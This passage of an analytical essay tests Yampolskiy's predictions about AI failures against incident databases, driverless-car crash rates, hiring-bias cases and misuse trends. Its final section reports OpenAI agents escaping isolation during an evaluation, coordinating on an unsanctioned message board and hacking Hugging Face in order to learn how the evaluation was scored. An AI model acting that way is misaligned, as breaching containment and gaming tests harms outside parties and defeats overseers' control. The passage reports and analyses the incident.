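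Aviation is also awkward for the vaccine argument. Decades of fatal crashes did not make regulators complacent. They investigated and tightened the rules.

Fridman argued for learning from warning shots, meaning accidents serious enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. He thinks people are good at defending themselves once they can see a danger, and that AI safety suffers because nobody has yet seen AI do mass damage. Clear cases of small-scale harm would show regulators what to regulate and engineers what to defend against. He added that the public might tolerate some deaths from automated vehicles because the technology is useful, but would react very differently to an AI that killed people deliberately. This answers Yampolskiy's comparison with smoking fairly well, since people do not judge risks by the number of deaths alone.

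Some evidence now supports Fridman. The OECD monitor's entry for 10 November 2026 reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June. The regulator is to enforce strict standards, require rapid reporting of incidents and impose penalties. A breach far short of a catastrophe was therefore followed within months by a plan for compulsory reporting, which the AIID did not have when it began. But this is only one announcement, and regulating AI companies is a much weaker measure than the permanent ban Yampolskiy wants.

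The LessWrong discussion *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?* mentions that Yudkowsky has long argued there will be no "fire alarm" for AGI. A fire alarm lets everyone leave the building without fear of looking foolish, and he expects no event to do the same for AGI. It is reasonable to say that such an event may never come, but much harder to show that it can't.

In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares take the more moderate position that warning shots are possible but easy to waste. A disaster would probably come from a fairly unintelligent system, and companies could blame the criminal who misused it or say that a smarter model would have been safer. After COVID, governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a shock can produce drastic action when people in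 power already have a plan. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq, which some officials had wanted before the September 11 attacks. The invasion also shows that the response to a shock may have little to do with its cause.

Yampolskiy's own claim that damage grows in proportion to AI capability supports the case for warning shots. If it is right, systems somewhat short of superintelligence should cause accidents somewhat short of extinction, which would give people several chances to react. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, writing that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Their view fits better with the fear that the first catastrophic failure would also be the last, but it also makes smaller accidents a poorer guide to how large that failure would be.

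## What the record since 2016 shows

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker drew eight predictions from the rule that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. None has a deadline, and most each need only a single mistake anywhere in the world to come true.

| Prediction | Result by December 2026 | Could it easily have been wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Joke software will occasionally fail to be funny | True | No |
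| Sex robots will leave users unsatisfied or carry on when they should stop | Unknown | No |
| Sarcasm detectors will confuse sarcastic and sincere statements | True | No |
| Video description software will misunderstand film plots | True | No |
| Software-generated virtual worlds may not be compelling | True | No |
| AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in a way a real doctor would not | Probably true | To some extent |
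| Employee screening software will be systematically biased and thus hire low performers | Bias found, low performers not shown | Yes |
| A Mars robot will misjudge its environment and fall into a crater | Half true | Yes |

A program whose jokes fell flat once in 1,000 attempts would confirm the prediction about jokes. Only a perfect sarcasm detector could refute the prediction about sarcasm, and people are not perfect at detecting it either. The prediction about virtual worlds uses the word "may", so it is compatible with any outcome. One disappointed customer would confirm the prediction about sex robots, but incident databases depend on journalists, and customers have little reason to tell them.

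The prediction about AI doctors is more informative, because it requires a mistake that a human doctor would not make. A program on Yampolskiy's 2020 list, which rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk, is close to what he predicted. Hospitals had given these patients such intensive care that they died less often than other pneumonia patients, so the program learned to associate asthma with survival. But it estimated risk rather than diagnosing patients, researchers caught the error before doctors relied on the program, and the work was older than the prediction.

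No Mars rover has fallen into a crater. Curiosity and Perseverance are both in craters, but NASA landed them there deliberately. The nearest case is Ingenuity, the small helicopter that Perseverance carried, which misjudged its environment but did not fall into a crater. In January 2024 it flew over sand so smooth that its navigation software probably had too few visual features to track, and a hard landing damaged its rotor blades and ended its mission.

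Even if all eight predictions came true, they would support only the rule that systems eventually fail. None of them is a prediction that failures will become more common or more serious.

### Hiring software

Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had built and abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that gave job applicants between one and five stars. Amazon had trained it on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon's engineers corrected for those terms but could not be sure the tool would not discriminate in other ways, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017. The case confirms the first half of the prediction.

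The second half does not follow from the first, despite the word "thus". Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for ten jobs, and 20 of each would be excellent. A tool that rejected every woman but ranked the men perfectly would be grossly unfair, but it would fill all ten jobs with excellent people. Bias makes the hires worse when it leaves too few good candidates, or when the tool also ranks the remaining ones badly.

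Reuters reported that Amazon's hiring tool often recommended unqualified candidates for all sorts of jobs because of problems with the underlying data. This fault was separate from the tool's bias against women. Amazon's recruiters never relied on its rankings alone, and nobody has shown that the tool caused the company to hire low performers.

Later cases leave the question open. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) mentions a LinkedIn search algorithm that apparently favoured men's profiles. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists an allegation that Eightfold AI's hiring tools secretly scored applicants for employers. Both cases are about harm to applicants, who have a reason to complain. An employer whose software picked poor workers might never notice, and would be unlikely to tell the press if it did. To find out, somebody would have to compare the later performance of people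 hired with and without the software.

### More incidents in total

The claim that failures grow with capability could mean that total incidents will increase, that each use will be more likely to go wrong, or that the worst possible harm will grow, and each of these needs different evidence.

The number of recorded AI incidents has grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives the AI Incident Database's count as 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The yearly count stayed below 100 until 2022. It includes both harms and near misses, and human editors check every submission. The OECD's automated monitor, which covers many languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months.

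These totals are not failure rates. As Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out, a raw count mixes three things, which an identity can separate:

recorded incidents = exposure × failures per use × share reported

For example, suppose that exposure rises tenfold, the failure rate halves and the share reported doubles:

| | Before | After |
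|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Failures per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Actual failures | 100 | 500 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 100 |

If AI use rose tenfold, each use became twice as safe, and failures became twice as likely to be reported, the database would show ten times as many incidents, although the real number had risen only fivefold. The 55% rise in recorded incidents in 2025 is similarly ambiguous. Assuming reporting did not change, failures per use fell by 22% if people used AI twice as much as in 2024, but rose by 29% if they used it only 20% more. Nobody knows how much AI use grew well enough to choose between these estimates.

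The share of incidents reported depends partly on how much time the editors have. Atherton reports that the database gained 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, where fake videos around an election had prompted him to read the local press and work back through older stories. Other entries in the batch cover events from as early as 2020. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

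Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. The database has one entry for the scandal, with no clear start or end date, but an editor could reasonably have made an entry for every family. Another entry covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. Some harms, such as a recommendation system's effect on political opinion, may be impossible to trace to individual victims.

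The choice of what to count can greatly change a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but three of the 12 were reports about whole groups of users, and three were safety tests. When the researchers estimated the number of harmful conversations behind each entry, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Most of that increase comes from the kind of report that happened to appear in 2025, so it can't be read as growth in the harm itself.

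Reporting delays tend to make the latest annual total too low at first. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days across 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles. At that pace, an incident in September would not appear until the following year. Stanford HAI notes that the AIID also keeps revising earlier years. The reporting lag would make recent growth look smaller than it is, unless reporting became faster.

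The actual number of incidents has very probably risen too. Billions of people now use general-purpose AI, and the failure rate would have had to fall extraordinarily fast to offset that growth in use. The forecast of more total incidents has therefore held up, but growth in use could explain the rise without any contribution from capability.

### Failures per use

Driverless cars offer the best test of whether systems fail more often per use, because some operators publish how many miles they drive. Waymo, which runs taxis without a human driver, has the most thoroughly studied record. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had, and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash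 type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Other researchers have found similar results with different data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for newer cars with modern driver assistance. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, puts Waymo's overall crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The result varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

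All of these studies compare a machine with people, so they do not show whether the machine improved. The reduction in injury crashes was 80% in the early study and 81% in the IIHS one, but the studies used different methods, so the similarity is hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that driverless-car incidents fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025, although they had to extrapolate some of the mileage. Abraham and colleagues also found a downward trend per mile, but it was not statistically significant. Together, these two results are modest evidence that the rate is falling.

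Total crashes can still increase when the crash rate falls. If the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles while mileage doubled, there would be 15% more incidents. Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, so it covered about 30 million miles in roughly two months, four times the distance in the first study. Waymo reports 544 fewer injury crashes, an 82% reduction, which implies that roughly 120 still happened.

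Crash rates also leave out failures that don't involve a collision. Atherton's list of incidents includes a Waymo taxi that reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, another that drove into a flooded road and was swept into a waterway, and others that entered closed construction zones. Such failures need their own rates, which nobody seems to have calculated.

The evidence on chatbots is more mixed. Stanford HAI reproduces a test by Artificial Analysis that scores 26 language models on how often they give a false answer instead of expressing uncertainty. The rates ranged from 22% to 94%. Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 26%, while its larger and generally more capable Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61%. The test does not penalise a model for declining to answer, so a model with less knowledge can score well by declining more often. This kind of reliability depends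 on how developers train a model as well as on how much knowledge it has.

Neither example supports a general rule that failures per use increase with capability. Yampolskiy could answer that people will give better systems harder jobs, where mistakes are more likely. That may be right, but then the harder jobs would cause the extra failures, and a fair test of the effect of capability would have to compare systems on equally hard jobs.

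### Deaths and misuse

Severity is harder to measure than frequency, since no database has a complete count of deaths caused by AI. Tuovinen, in *Death by AI*, searched three databases for fatal or nearly fatal cases when the AIID held about 1,000 incidents. More than 50 cases involved robots of various kinds, including well over 30 fatal accidents with autonomous vehicles. Most of those accidents involved Teslas, and it was often unclear whether Autopilot was on. About 15 cases involved military uses, where a person usually made the decision to attack. In two cases, people suspected a chatbot of driving somebody to suicide. These figures show that AI systems have been involved in many deaths, but they do not account for how much the systems were used or show a trend over time.

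The deadliest failures have not always involved the most capable systems. The two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, software pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. That software was far simpler than any modern chatbot, but it was dangerous because it could move the controls of a passenger jet.

Hoffmann concludes from her review of AIID incidents that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". She supports this with cases but does not calculate a correlation. In one case, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sent someone else to take an English test required for British visas. Although the software flagged 97% of the recordings, human reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. A more capable system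 might well have done less damage. But the cases come from a period when few organisations gave highly capable AI much independence, so they are weak evidence of what happens when many do.

A growing share of recorded incidents involves people causing harm on purpose, a category Yampolskiy's lists left out. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of all reported incidents. In the AI Incident Database's copy of the MIT classification, 416 of 988 incidents (42%) are intentional. A language model classified the incidents, and it reportedly agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other.

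Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents herself. She linked 89 to errors, malfunctions or bias in the AI. In 48, somebody had intended harm, but she could not tell whether a user had misused an ordinary system or a developer had built a harmful one. The total number of incidents therefore overstates the number of AI failures as Yampolskiy defined them, perhaps by a factor of about two. Incapable systems account for a falling share of incidents, but the number of such failures may still have risen. If the share fell from half of 100 incidents to a third of 362, the number would rise from 50 to about 120.

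The growth in misuse does fit the part of Yampolskiy's forecast about premeditated incidents, for which his timeline contained no evidence. In these cases, more capable software does add to the harm. A scammer who clones a daughter's voice to demand money from her mother, for example, benefits as the software improves.

### A higher ceiling on harm

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two people from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about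 700 had joined an attack lasting several days. The agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

No system on the 2016 list could have carried out this break-in, which needed agents that could plan, work together and get through another company's defences. It also meets Yampolskiy's definition of an AI failure. He excluded hacking by people, but here AI systems did the hacking, and their developer had not sanctioned it.

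The break-in would add one to a yearly total of incidents, and so would the case in Atherton's list in which scammers used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to ask its owners for a vet's fee. Counting incidents is therefore a poor way to notice a new kind of danger. But a single event doesn't show how often similar agents would behave this way, or whether the next generation would do so more or less often.

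The record best supports a version of the scaling claim in which greater capability raises the maximum harm a system can cause. It does not support Yampolskiy's view that harm is proportionate to capability, because harm also depends on what the system has access to. The flight-control software on the 737 MAX had very little capability but a great deal of access. OpenAI's agents had the skill to attack another company and could reach it because their isolation failed. Better isolation would have limited the harm they could do without making them less capable.
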